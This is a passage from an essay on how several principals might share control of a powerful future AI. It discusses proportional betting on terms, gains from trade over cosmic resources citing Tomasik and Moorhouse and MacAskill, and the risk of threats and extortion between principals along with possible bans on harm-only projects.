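Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks a flood this year is 80% likely while B thinks it is 20% likely. The weights become 80 to 20 in A's favour if the flood comes, and 80 to 20 in B's favour if it doesn't. If A and B divide next year's terms in proportion to the new weights, each expects to get 68% of them (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), so both prefer this to an even split.

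The arrangement is a bet, and A and B can't both be right about their chances. A principal that keeps predicting badly could lose almost all its influence, which is hard to reconcile with a right to a fixed share. A guaranteed minimum would limit the loss but also reduce the gain each side expects.

### Trade and threats over long-run resources

The gains from trade could be very large if the principals are dividing resources far beyond Earth. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), two groups compete to control a powerful AI. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals. Winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth nothing, so an even contest is worth 50 to each. Instead, they could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects and other animals the first group cares about least, and keep some of every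 species. Tomasik suggests this could be worth 60 to each side.

Tomasik expects even principals who don't mind risk to gain from trade, because one may need planets for raw materials while another needs stars for energy. Those who dislike risk gain more. For example, someone who wants only one immortal copy of themselves could give up nearly all their chance of controlling everything in exchange for near certainty of getting that copy. Agents with convex valuations, however, might prefer the gamble. Deals would also be hard to enforce, since a message from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies to its centre and back would take 110 million years. Tomasik therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before anyone sets out.

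In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill are also hopeful about trade. They think superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and find deals that humans would miss. Some deals would serve two goals with the same resources. For example, if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, the two groups could create beings that have both.

They expect smaller gains if each side always wants more resources and has its own very specific use for them. In that case, similar principals may have less to trade than different ones. For example, two people who both value worship but serve different gods can't combine their aims, but either could make a good deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

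Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If bad outcomes count for more than good ones, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem deeply, and that there is little public research on it because writing about threats may encourage them.

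The number of draws affects threats the same way it affects trades. After one decisive draw, the winner has little to gain by threatening the losers, who have no future terms to surrender. With 60 draws, C always has something that A could extort. Suppose A could use its term for a project that is worthless to A but would make C worse off by 10, and A demands C's two balls in the next draw in exchange for dropping it. If those balls are worth 2 to C, C would rather give them up. C's best protection is that it might control a later term and retaliate, but retaliation could also lead to a series of threats that leaves everyone worse off.

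The principals can agree before the first draw to ban projects whose only purpose is to harm another principal, and to cancel any trade of balls made under threat of such a project. Enforcement will be hard, because a principal who makes such a threat can always claim to want the project for its own sake. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or that every side would accept it. A more modest safeguard is a short list of things that no controller may do. Heitzig and colleagues want a similar limit on the options in their own methods, because those methods will occasionally let a stubborn minority win.
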